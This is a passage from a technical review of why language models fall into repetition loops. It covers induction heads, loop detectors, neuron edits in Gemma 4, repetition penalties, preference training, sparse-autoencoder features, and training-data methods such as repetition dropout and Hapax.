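Other sampling settings changed along with the temperature, so temperature may not account for the whole difference. All these runs mildly penalized tokens that had already appeared, but loops still occurred. Statement loops were rare in models without reasoning training, but numerical loops were common in every kind of model.

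Copying is an obvious candidate cause of numerical loops, because in many of these problems copying is correct for a long time. The decimal expansion of 1/193 repeats every 192 digits, so a model asked for 250 digits should write the full cycle, copy its first 58 digits, and then stop. An induction head could help with the copying, but the induction rule has no stopping condition.

Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues count any run of repeating digits longer than 500 as a loop, reasoning that no problem requires more precision than that. But one of their sample problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct response would end in 700 zeros and count as a loop.

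The first of their two pieces of evidence about attention is that the models attend mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the last 128 tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped. Once repeated text fills those last tokens, most of the attention to recent text goes to the repetition. This explains how a loop could sustain itself, but the pattern also occurs in normal writing, so it doesn't show that the heads involved have changed their behaviour.

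The second part concerns words such as "But" and "Wait", which often open a sentence that questions the previous one. Just before a statement loop, these words become more frequent, and the model attends more to their earlier occurrences. This behavior matches a self-finding head rather than an induction head. Attention to these words may also rise simply because there are more of them. Duan and colleagues mention induction heads only as earlier research and didn't remove or patch any heads.

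Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, changed the attention itself. When their detector predicts a loop, the system reduces attention to words that receive a larger share of it in the output than in the prompt, and brings the prompt's overall share closer to its level in normal answers. This lowered the loop rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, so attention plays some causal part in these loops. But the system adjusts whole layers, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect, if any, comes from induction heads.

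### Errors in learning and the limits of temperature

Pipis and colleagues attribute loops in reasoning models to imperfect learning. They tested several models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and counted an output as looping if the same 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its outputs, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate, looped in only 4%. If the smaller model had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would loop just as rarely. It looped in 51% of its outputs on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

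In the maze described in the first section, the learning error is that the model can't tell the branches apart. A second maze shows a smaller error. Its training walks choose among five branches at random, so a perfect model would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained transformer came close, but its small errors tended to favour the same branches on every visit. Under greedy decoding, it returned to the branch it favoured most about 12 times on average, and only 44% of its walks reached the goal.

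Copying earlier choices can't fully explain why the model tends to favour the same branch when it returns to the hub. Pipis and colleagues tested this by looking at the branch the model ranked second, which greedy decoding never picks. That branch stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, compared with 80% for the first choice. The model could still be copying from the prompt, which lists all the connections in the maze. A head could find the hub in that list and keep favouring the same branch after it.

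Raising the temperature solved the problem almost completely in the second maze. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as long as those of a perfect model. Raising the temperature helped less in a version of the first maze whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the model took an average of 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect model, and reached the goal only 72% of the time. The added randomness got the model out of the loop, but the model still gave the right branch too little probability, so it wandered. In the AIME tests, the smaller models also still wrote longer outputs than their teacher at temperatures where loops had nearly disappeared.

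The mazes also show that self-reinforcement isn't automatic in a transformer. In the version with exploration, the probability of returning to the start stayed roughly constant however often the model had already returned. But when one in a thousand training walks was a pure loop, that probability climbed towards 1 with each return. The tendency to continue a repetition may therefore come from a small amount of repetitive training text, even if attention heads carry it out.

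### When an idea repeats in new words

Some reasoning loops begin before any sentence repeats. Pipis and colleagues describe OpenThinker3-1.5B working on a problem about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words. The model restated over and over, in different words, that each pair is in alphabetical order. It later began repeating the same sentences exactly.

A strict induction head can't explain the first stage, because the wording keeps changing. Looser matching by meaning might contribute, but a model with no better next step would also return to the same idea without copying. Token-level copying would produce the second stage.

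Pipis and colleagues tested how much the text itself causes looping by having the teacher continue the smaller model's unfinished reasoning. On the letter problem, they cut the text just before the final loop. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations made progress, while all five of the smaller model's looped. The repeated explanations in the context were therefore not enough on their own to make the teacher loop.

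Another problem required listing sets of digits that add up to 17. This time they cut the text after the smaller model had begun repeating one line of sums, and the teacher got stuck in the same loop in all five greedy continuations. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations made progress, compared with 10 of the smaller model's. Exact repetition in the text can therefore cause looping even in a model that rarely loops on its own. The induction account would predict this, but neither test examined the heads.

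LoopGuard's detector measures repeated words, so it is likely to miss the earlier stage, a limitation that Xu, Wu and colleagues list. The same problem could arise with the self-correction loops in the newer model Gemma 4, which the next section covers.

Duan and colleagues tried to detect the earlier stage from the model's internal activity. They grouped sentences by their vectors in the last layer and found that a model often cycled through the same few groups before it repeated any wording. A detector based on these vectors caught 64 to 76% of statement loops, an average of 36 to 51 sentences before the exact repetition began. They then inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. A 7-billion-parameter model finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88% of outputs, compared with 80% when the instruction came only after a sentence had repeated. They did not report how many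 of the answers were correct.

The detector also flagged 24 to 34% of outputs that never looped. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it caught 74% of the outputs that would loop, with a false-alarm rate of 24%. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 outputs would loop, the detector would stop 37 of them early and interrupt 228 outputs that would not have looped.

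## Gemma 4's looping lists: repairs that leave attention heads alone

LoopGuard acts only once a loop has appeared. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead edited a model's weights once, before it generated any text. They changed only the feed-forward layers of Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google. If such edits can stop loops while leaving the attention heads unchanged, a model might keep the copying it needs for in-context learning.

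### Forty-one entries for Volans

The Gemma 4 models tend to loop when a user asks for a long factual list, such as every episode of a television series or the 151 original Pokémon. With its reasoning mode off, the smallest model, E2B, looped in 7 of 8 runs when asked for the 88 constellations in alphabetical order. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly correct. The model then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88, while the numbers beside it kept rising.

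Lazaridis and colleagues call this a soft loop, as opposed to a tight loop, in which the model repeats exactly the same tokens. Their detector reports a tight loop if the output ends with at least three copies of a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens, and a soft loop if at least four lines in a row have the same content. On 81 outputs that people had also judged, it caught 82% of the repetitive ones, and 88% of its detections were correct.

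The loop may have begun because the model had almost run out of names. Virgo is 86th of the 88 constellations in alphabetical order, but the model reached it at entry 47. It had skipped about 40 names and had only Volans and Vulpecula left to fill 41 places. This resembles the impasse that Duan and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require a copying head. Copying could have taken over afterwards, but not through a head that matched only the full stop after each number. At entry 49, such a head would have found 48 earlier names to copy, and only one of them was Volans.

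### From the loop word to a few neurons

To find neurons worth editing, the researchers recorded one looping run from each model. They set the output of each layer's attention or feed-forward part to zero in turn, and measured how much the probability of the next loop token changed. For the three models with ordinary feed-forward layers, they then scored every neuron $n$ in a promising layer:

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log p(t)}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

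Here $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activity at position $p$, and $t$ is the loop token. The derivative gives the change in the token's log-probability for a small change in the neuron's activity, so the score estimates how the log-probability would change if the activity were set to zero. A negative score marks a neuron that supports the loop. For example, a neuron with an activity of 2 and a derivative of 0.05 at a single position scores −0.1, so setting its activity to zero should make the loop token about 10% less probable.

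The researchers used the scores only to find candidates. They chose the final edits by generating complete answers to eight list prompts and comparing the number of loops and the results on standard benchmarks.

| Model | Edit | Loops in the 128 runs used to choose the edit | Loops in 96 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron's output reversed, another's tripled | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
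| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

The 26B model is a mixture of experts, so its feed-forward layers contain many sub-networks (experts) and use only a few for each token. The model used the three chosen experts for less than 6% of tokens before the recorded loop and for more than 60% during it.

In E2B, setting the three most loop-supporting neurons of one layer to zero still left 4 loops in 128 runs, each stuck on a constellation, apparently because other neurons could keep the loop going. Reversing the strongest neuron worked better because that neuron then counteracted the loop.

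### New runs and random edits

Across all four models, loops in the new runs fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. All of these loops came from reworded versions of four prompts the researchers had used to choose the edits. The other two prompts asked for the US states and the chemical elements, and no model looped on either, with or without the edit. The test therefore shows that the edits work with new wording and new random seeds, but it provides little evidence about other tasks.

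As a control, Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits per model that matched the chosen edit in layer, size and type. The table shows the random edits' average loop rates, converted to loops per 48 runs.

| Model | Reasoning mode | No edit | Random edit (average) | Chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | On | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| | Off | 6 | 4.0 | 0 |
| E4B | On | 9 | 6.4 | 2 |
| | Off | 9 | 8.2 | 0 |
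| 31B | On | 13 | 8.4 | 3 |
| | Off | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 26B | On | 5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| | Off | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |

With random edits, the total was about 33 loops, so such edits account for more than a third of the fall from 46 to 12. Unlike in Doan and colleagues' test, a random edit could also have caused loops in runs that would otherwise have been fine, which makes the comparison fairer. The comparison clearly supports the choice of neurons in E4B, and also supports it in 31B with reasoning on and E2B with reasoning off. In 26B, switching off three random experts worked about as well as switching off the chosen ones.

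The neuron rankings also changed a lot between loops. When the researchers repeated the ranking on six looping runs each from E4B and 31B, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the layer they had edited. Even for two loops from the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. In 31B, removing only the neurons that ranked highly on both of two prompts left at least 9 loops in 64 runs, compared with 13 before. Removing the combined set of top neurons from each prompt stopped all 13. Which neurons support a loop therefore seems to depend heavily on what the model is repeating.

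The paper's title refers to a simpler edit to E2B that reverses one neuron. This edit removed all 13 loops in the runs used to choose it. In the new runs, it stopped five of the six loops but started three others, leaving four. It also reduced the number of answers that ended naturally from 90 to 81 out of 96.

The two-neuron version had a similar drawback. With reasoning on, E2B finished 33 of 48 answers instead of 44 and listed about 13 fewer distinct items per answer. With reasoning off, the edit stopped the loops but barely changed the average number of distinct items, so it didn't help the model recall the missing names.

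The four chosen edits changed scores on five standard benchmarks by between −0.9 and +2.0 points. None of these benchmarks separately measures how much a model gains from examples in its prompt, so the edits' effect on in-context learning is unknown. The edits leave the attention heads in place, but that doesn't guarantee they preserve in-context learning, because silencing late neurons in Llama 3.1 damaged it nearly as much as removing the heads did.

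### Endless self-correction

The runs so far stopped after 1,536 tokens. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, E2B and E4B still rarely looped, but the two larger models failed in a different way. The table gives the results for 48 runs with reasoning on, using three difficult lists.

| Model | Tight or soft loops | Endless self-correction | Ended naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, no edit | 26 | 6 | 16 |
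| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 26B, no edit | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |

In these runs, a model could spend thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode of *The Wire*, proposing an answer, rejecting it and starting again in new words. Both models would score better on a count of loops, but both finished fewer answers. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models cannot recall the fact, and an edit that reduces repetition cannot supply it.

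The edit to 31B also seems to have removed some useful repetition. Before finishing the constellation list, the original model often checked the last letters of the alphabet and wrote "(none)" after each one. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, it completed the list in 5 of 8 runs. The edited model completed it in only one, and in the others it skipped this final check and kept correcting itself.

### What a repetition penalty breaks

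A repetition penalty also leaves the attention heads alone. It lowers the logit of every token already in the context, dividing the logit by a fixed number if it is positive and multiplying it by that number if it is negative. Suppose a token that should be repeated has a logit of 12, and an unused alternative has a logit of 10. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the first logit to about 10.4, which still ranks first, but a penalty of 1.30 lowers it to about 9.2, below the alternative.

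Repetition penalties are especially likely to damage program code, because it has to repeat the same commands many times. Lazaridis and colleagues asked E4B 30 times to write a long Rust program. With a penalty of 1.30, 22 outputs ran to the 4,096-token limit, and at least 20 of those contained broken or invented code. In one, the model replaced the standard command "writeln!" with "writable!", which does not exist. A penalty of 1.15 caused no such damage, and 31B wrote sound code at every setting. Without a penalty, the edited E4B passed all 30 runs. The test used only one prompt, so a penalty of 1.15 may still be harmful on others.

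Stopping a loop in code doesn't necessarily produce a working program. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CodeLlama-7B on a set of prompts taken from repetitive code. With greedy decoding, no output ended naturally, and 46% compiled. A repetition penalty let 72% of outputs end naturally, but only 41% compiled. Many of the loops repeated a grammatical structure with new contents, much as Gemma's lists repeat a name beside new numbers. A penalty aimed at repeated grammar let 91% end naturally, and 81% compiled.

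The standard penalty can also fail to stop a loop. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that it is the same after one occurrence of a token as after a hundred, so it cannot offset the token's rising probability as it repeats. A frequency penalty grows with the count, but over a long output it eventually suppresses common words too. Under a frequency penalty, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to repeating another.

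Ginart and colleagues propose a penalty, based on file compression, that lowers a token's score if the token would extend a match between the latest text and earlier text. This is close to the induction rule in reverse, so it could also suppress repetition that the user wants. They warn that it may do worse when a user asks for the letter "a" 100 times.

### Training on the first repeated token

Final-token preference training changes the model's weights more broadly than the neuron edits do. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed it against overused words, such as the character name "Elara", which Gemma 3 12B wrote about 85,000 times as often as people do. Each training example is a text cut off just before the unwanted word, with one rejected next token and several acceptable ones. For each acceptable token, the training reduces

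$$w \cdot \log\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is its logit minus the rejected token's, and $m$ is the lead it should reach. The weight $w$ is $(m-\Delta)/m$, limited to between 0 and 1. With $m=2$, a token 1 logit behind gets full weight, a token 1 logit ahead gets half, and a token 2 logits ahead gets none. Two further terms keep the logits close to their original values, holding the rest of the vocabulary more tightly than the tokens in the example.

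*Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a 2026 post by the small-model developer Liquid AI, adapts the method to loops. Liquid AI lets a model loop, finds the first token of the first repeat, and trains the model to prefer up to 20 alternatives there. In an early version of one of the company's own models, this reduced looping from 10.2% to 1.4% of answers to hard mathematics and coding prompts. The most common rejected tokens included "the", "So" and "Wait". Suppressing these too much harms reasoning, so the company limited how often they appeared in the training examples.

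Lazaridis and colleagues compared this training with a neuron edit in Qwen3.5-4B, on 400 prompts held out from both methods. By Liquid AI's definition, the original model looped on 181 of them. Reversing 100 neurons in one layer reduced this to 104, and preference training reduced it to zero. But on 113 of those 181 prompts, the trained model's answers still ran to the length limit. Over all 400 prompts, the number of answers that ended naturally rose from 95 to 166 with the neuron edit and to 189 with the training.

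The training is also easy to overdo. When it continued through all the examples instead of stopping early, 26 loops remained, and accuracy on school math problems fell from 88% to 15%. In Gemma's E4B, the method produced only about 2,000 training examples instead of 20,000 and left 18 loops in new runs, compared with 2 after the three-neuron edit.

The success in Qwen doesn't rule out copying as the cause of the loops. At the first token of the first repeat, the context already contains one full copy of the text, so an induction head could be promoting that token. Training could outweigh the head's contribution without changing the head.

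### Features that respond to repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that represents a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, and researchers can strengthen or weaken them in the same way.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, strengthened features one at a time in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and called a feature a repetition feature if the resulting text was repetitive enough. On questions that ask for lists, strengthening all the repetition features in one layer of GPT-2 raised a repetition score from 0.37 to 0.72 out of 1, while strengthening the same number of random features left it at 0.37.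 The score was almost bound to rise with the repetition features, because the researchers had chosen them for making text repetitive.

Most of the features that turned up repeatedly concerned names, times or mathematics. When the researchers strengthened a feature for periods of time, the model answered a physics question by writing "period" over and over. A feature that promotes certain words at every step could cause this repetition without copying earlier text, so these features may be of little use for explaining how natural loops arise.

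Weakening the features is a better test. In the same layer of GPT-2, it lowered the repetition score on list questions from 0.37 to 0.19 but had little effect on ordinary questions, where there was less repetition to remove. Yao and colleagues don't report a comparison with weakening random features, so some of the improvement could come from disturbing the model. The new answers were not always better. When asked for famous English songs, the original GPT-2 kept listing "The Godfather", while the altered model listed "Gone With the Wind" by Eminem.

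In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) started instead from endless loops that Qwen models had produced by themselves. They compared each repeated token's features at its first and last occurrence and kept the features that had grown most. In Qwen3-8B, one such feature rose sharply when the loop began and stayed near zero in ordinary text. Weakening these features reduced repetition, and strengthening them caused it.

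But the same features were also highly active when the model correctly repeated a user's question or copied the options of a multiple-choice test. The team had expected harmless repetition to have separate features, and when it didn't, they decided against training the model to suppress these ones. Instead, they strengthened the features during reinforcement learning, so that one answer in each group was likely to loop and the training could penalise it. Loops became much rarer than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models tested, but benchmark results were mixed. Qwen3-30B-A3B's score, for example, rose from 76.6 to 82.4 on multilingual mathematics problems but fell by about 1 point on a common-sense test.

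### Do these neurons depend on induction heads?

These results may reflect the cascade that Doan and colleagues proposed, in which such neurons act on signals from induction heads. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* presents this cascade as established, although the evidence from Llama 3.1 fits other arrangements equally well. The features in *Qwen-Scope* are consistent with the cascade, since induction heads would also be active in both harmless and endless repetition. But a feature that merely detected repeated text, whatever caused the repetition, would behave the same way.

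The other explanation is that such loops don't require a special copying head. Vera Zúñiga contrasts explanations based on copying circuits with one by Fu and colleagues (2021), in which loops follow from the statistics of language because some words are probable after many others. Liquid AI likewise attributes loops to overtrained words, uncertainty, self-reinforcement and low-temperature decoding, without naming a component that copies. This explanation fits the start of the loop in the constellation list, when the model had almost run out of names.

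Ending a loop by editing a neuron does not show whether the neuron was passing on an induction head's signal or raising the repeated word's logit independently. In the first section's worked example, the copied token leads by only 0.44 logits after four copies, so any edit that lowers its logit by 0.5 ends that loop, whichever role the neuron had.

The order of the layers doesn't settle it either. In one E2B loop, the model gave the start of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997 as the next token. Removing the attention output of layer 14 lowered this almost to zero, as did removing the feed-forward output of layer 13 or 15. The neurons that the researchers edited are in layers 10 and 12, so they cannot be using the output of attention in layer 14, though they could depend on heads in earlier layers. In 26B, the attention layer that most supported the loop was layer 16, and the chosen experts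 are in layers 21 and 22, so they could be acting on what that attention layer had copied. But in this model, the chosen edit did no better than random ones.

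## Training data, and a model trained not to copy

Besides the causes inside a finished model discussed so far, models may repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) make the main case for this in *Repetition In Repetition Out*. They measure repetition with rep-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one. "The cat saw the cat" contains four such sequences, and one is a repeat, so its rep-2 is 25%.

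They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and biomedical papers. They sorted each collection by rep-2, split it into six parts with equal word counts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. In every collection, models trained on more repetitive parts generated more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The generated text had a rep-2 more than ten times that of the training text.

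Sorting text by repetition also sorts it by kind of writing, since a list of match results repeats more than an essay does, so the correlation could partly reflect other differences. A test on Llama 2 7B has the same problem. The model's output had a rep-2 of 48% before further training, 15% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and 54% after training on Wikipedia text in the same format. Alpaca is about half as repetitive as the Wikipedia set (5.5% against 10.3%), but the two also differ in almost every other way.

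The recent history of looping is also consistent with training data playing a role. Pipis and colleagues note that looping became less severe as instruction data improved and models grew, then returned with reasoning models, whose training examples often include backtracking and reconsideration. Duan and colleagues add that the usual filters, which look for repeated word sequences, miss the resulting reasoning loops.

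### Hiding repeated words from attention

To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues kept the text the same and changed which tokens the model could attend to during training. Their method, repetition dropout, finds every two-token sequence that occurs more than once in a passage and hides it from attention with a probability of 60%, separately in each layer. A control hides the same number of randomly chosen tokens. Nothing is hidden after training. The table gives the rep-2 of greedy continuations, in percent.

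| Training text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated tokens hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.1 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| FreeLaw | 51.7 | 38.8 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| OpenWebText2 | 74.0 | 63.4 | 25.2 | 4.5 |

Hiding repeated tokens reduced repetition far more than hiding random ones, but it made the models worse at predicting real text. On Wikitext-103, perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3, compared with 23.5 for the control. Higher dropout rates reduced repetition further but also increased perplexity.

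This is good evidence that loops depend on what a model learns from repetition. But it doesn't favour training data over induction heads as the cause, because the method also interferes with how those heads develop. The two heads of the induction circuit are in different layers, and both must read the earlier pair. If each layer hides the pair with a probability of 60%, both heads can read it in only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases for any two layers. Training therefore reinforces the circuit much less. Li and colleagues didn't look for induction heads in their models, so we don't know how much the circuit weakened.

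They also argue that earlier remedies work because they penalise repetition in the training text. Fu and colleagues' remedy merges pairs of words that are probable after many others. Merging only the repeated pairs gave nearly the same result as merging all of them (a rep-2 of 43.6% against 41.9%), while merging an equal number of random pairs made repetition worse. The evidence is weaker for ScaleGrad, a training method that favours words not yet used in the text. Limiting it to repeated words reduced rep-2 from 47.1% to 17.5%, but limiting it to an equally large random set still reduced rep-2 to 23.0%, so most of its benefit doesn't require targeting repetition.

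Li and colleagues also asked which repeated words a model predicts by looking back. They sorted 300 repeats from Wikipedia text by purpose and hid the earlier occurrence of each from the model. The probability of words tied to the article's subject fell noticeably, but that of grammatical words and stock phrases such as "pair of" hardly changed. So the model mostly uses copying for names and topic words, which it can't predict from general knowledge of English.

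### How repetitive text builds copying heads

Training data and induction heads could be two stages of one cause, with repetitive text producing the heads and the heads then producing loops. Aoyama and colleagues provide evidence for the first stage. They describe a text by two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text with a different token after them. Reliability is how often that earlier continuation follows again. They trained 60 small two-layer models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, and found a boundary below which induction heads did not form. Their fitted curve puts it at

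$$r = 0.156\, f^{-0.378}$$

where $f$ is frequency, $r$ is reliability, and the best head has a prefix-matching score of 0.5. If half of all tokens are recurrences, the old continuation has to follow about 20% of the time. If a tenth are, it has to follow 37% of the time, and if a hundredth are, 89%.

Reliability matters more than frequency in forming induction heads. A text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as one with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but heads formed only in models trained on the first. This makes sense because copying is a poor way to predict the next token if it is wrong nine times out of ten. In a separate test on natural text, no induction heads formed when 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair, and above that level more repetition produced stronger heads.

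In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads to particular training passages in Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters. The most influential passages were often highly repetitive, including XML files and gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". When they retrained the models without the most influential passages (at most 10% of the data), the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating these passages made the heads form sooner, while removing or duplicating the same amount of randomly chosen data had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength either way, so filtering out the most repetitive text would probably delay the heads but not prevent them.

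None of these experiments measured loops in the models' output. Li and colleagues measured repetition and Aoyama and colleagues measured induction heads, but neither group measured both. It is plausible that training text affects induction heads, which then cause loops, though no single experiment has tested the whole chain.

### Seeing the same document many times

Repetition within a document differs from training on the same document many times. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, studied repeated training and found that it can damage induction heads. The two are easy to confuse, and Duan and colleagues credit Hernandez and colleagues with the principle that Li and colleagues proposed.

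In the main experiment, 90% of the training tokens came from text the model saw once and 10% from a small portion it saw repeatedly. The harm was greatest at a middling number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made it perform about as well as a model half its size. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model was memorising the repeated portion at the expense of everything else. By their rough figures, the average loss (the penalty that training tries to minimise) is 2.0 nats per token for a model of this size and 2.2 for one half as large. A model that used half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth perfectly would average 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0, even though it would be worse at new text. On this account, fewer repeats do less harm because the repeated portion is too large to memorise, and more repeats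 do less harm because memorising a tiny portion takes little capacity.

Repeated training data harmed copying more than general prediction. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied a paragraph from *Harry Potter* only as well as models a third of their size. Their general prediction worsened by at most as much as it would from a 15% reduction in size. Prefix-matching scores also fell more than general performance did.

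In most models, the paragraph became easier to predict with each further copy, but in the worst-affected two-layer model, extra copies didn't help. A head that relied on fixed word associations seemed to have replaced that model's induction head. This result is consistent with induction heads causing self-reinforcement, although memorisation may also have damaged other parts of the model. Hernandez and colleagues didn't report whether the model looped less in its own writing.

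The two kinds of repetition may therefore have opposite effects on loops. Duan and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from training data to prevent repetition. But if duplicate documents weaken induction heads, removing them could strengthen the heads and make loops more persistent.

### Hapax: no credit for copied tokens

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to keep induction heads from forming in the first place. Their method is called Hapax, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. Training normally uses every token in the text to adjust the model. Hapax ignores a token if it and the token before it have already appeared together earlier in the same context. The ignored positions are

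$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

where $x_j$ is the token at position $j$. If "South Crater" appears twice, the second "South" counts but the second "Crater" doesn't, because an induction head could have predicted it. The model still reads the ignored tokens as context.

The Hapax model and an ordinary one each have 1 billion parameters and were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. The Hapax rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens. A stricter version also treats similar tokens as matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it, and excludes 52.5%.

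To test copying, each model was given 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and had to predict the last one. By the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower in the Hapax model than in the ordinary one, and 89% lower in the stricter version. The drop was caused by which tokens were excluded, not by the smaller amount of training. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.7% in the ordinary model, 93.5% in a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, and 13.3% in Hapax. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in Hapax.

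Two earlier attempts to suppress induction heads show how strongly training on ordinary text favours copying. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the heads' attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead, so a low prefix-matching score doesn't guarantee that a model can't copy. When they reset heads whose scores rose too high, a smaller model developed three times as many such heads.

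The Hapax rule removes the reward for copying and, in effect, also trains the model to avoid repeating pairs. Suppose the context contains "South Crater" and the model has just read "South" again. Training ignores the next token if it is "Crater" but counts it if it is "Pole". Since "Crater" never follows in the cases that count, the model does best by giving it a probability close to zero. Consistent with this, six of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token to be copied, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

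This makes Hapax a poor predictor of normal text, where common pairs such as "of the" recur often. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model (perplexities of about 43 and 14).

### What the model can still learn from its prompt

Şahin and colleagues tested learning from five examples on two kinds of task. In extractive tasks, such as picking the first of three words, the answer is in the question. In abstractive tasks, such as naming the capital of a country, the model has to produce the answer itself. The table shows accuracy in percent on some of these tasks.

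| Task | Kind | Ordinary model | Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of three words | Extractive | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Person named in a sentence | Extractive | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Plural of a noun | Abstractive | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Past tense of a verb | Abstractive | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Capital of a country | Abstractive | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Sentiment of a passage | Abstractive | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Topic of a news story | Abstractive | 32.7 | 5.6 |

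Hapax did worse than the ordinary model on nearly all the extractive tasks. On the 34 abstractive tasks, the averages were close, at 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. Suppressing copying further, in the stricter version, lowered the average to 10.9%. At 2.8 billion parameters, Hapax averaged 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%.

The bottom two rows of the table are classification tasks, where the right label has often appeared in the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with examples that never included the right answer. The ordinary model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, so it had mostly been reusing labels from its examples, much like the models in Liu's tests with one repeated label. Hapax's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. Over all 34 tasks, Hapax now scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%.

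They conclude that Hapax is less affected by label copying, which is true, but the new test also favours a model that avoids words it has already seen. When there are only a few possible labels, avoiding the ones in the examples makes the right answer much easier to find. The larger Hapax model scored 86.7% on sentiment when no example had the right label and 28.8% when some could, so it was probably avoiding earlier labels. The plural and past-tense tasks are better evidence that Hapax can still learn from examples, because an earlier answer is seldom correct in those tasks and keeping the right answer out of the examples didn't change the scores.

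Removing induction heads from a finished Llama model badly damaged its ability to learn from examples, while Hapax kept much of that ability on abstractive tasks. This may be partly because a model trained without much copying develops other ways to use its examples. Function-vector heads still formed in Hapax, and removing them still reduced its performance. Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less harm to Hapax. The tasks also differ, since the Foo and Bar tests used on Llama require the model to reuse a label from the prompt. Hapax learns to avoid that kind of reuse, so it might fail those tests too.

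The Hapax study also casts doubt on a common measure of in-context learning, which compares how well a model predicts tokens late and early in a text. Chen and colleagues found that this measure rose and fell with induction heads in their retrained models, and took this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But Şahin and colleagues found that the ordinary model's sudden improvement on this measure disappeared when they counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict. The measure mostly reflects copying, so it is a poor guide to how well a model does tasks such as forming plurals.

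### Does Hapax loop less?

Nobody appears to have measured how often Hapax falls into loops. The closest evidence is a small fluency test in which Şahin and colleagues gave each model 20 tokens of ordinary text, let it write up to 128 more, and had GPT-4o-mini rate 100 continuations. GPT-4o-mini rated 84% of the ordinary model's texts as not fluent, and it rated Hapax's texts as somewhat fluent more often than the ordinary model's. In the published examples, the ordinary model soon begins to repeat itself, while Hapax continues the story. These results are encouraging, but fluency ratings don't measure how often a model loops, and there are too few examples to estimate that rate.

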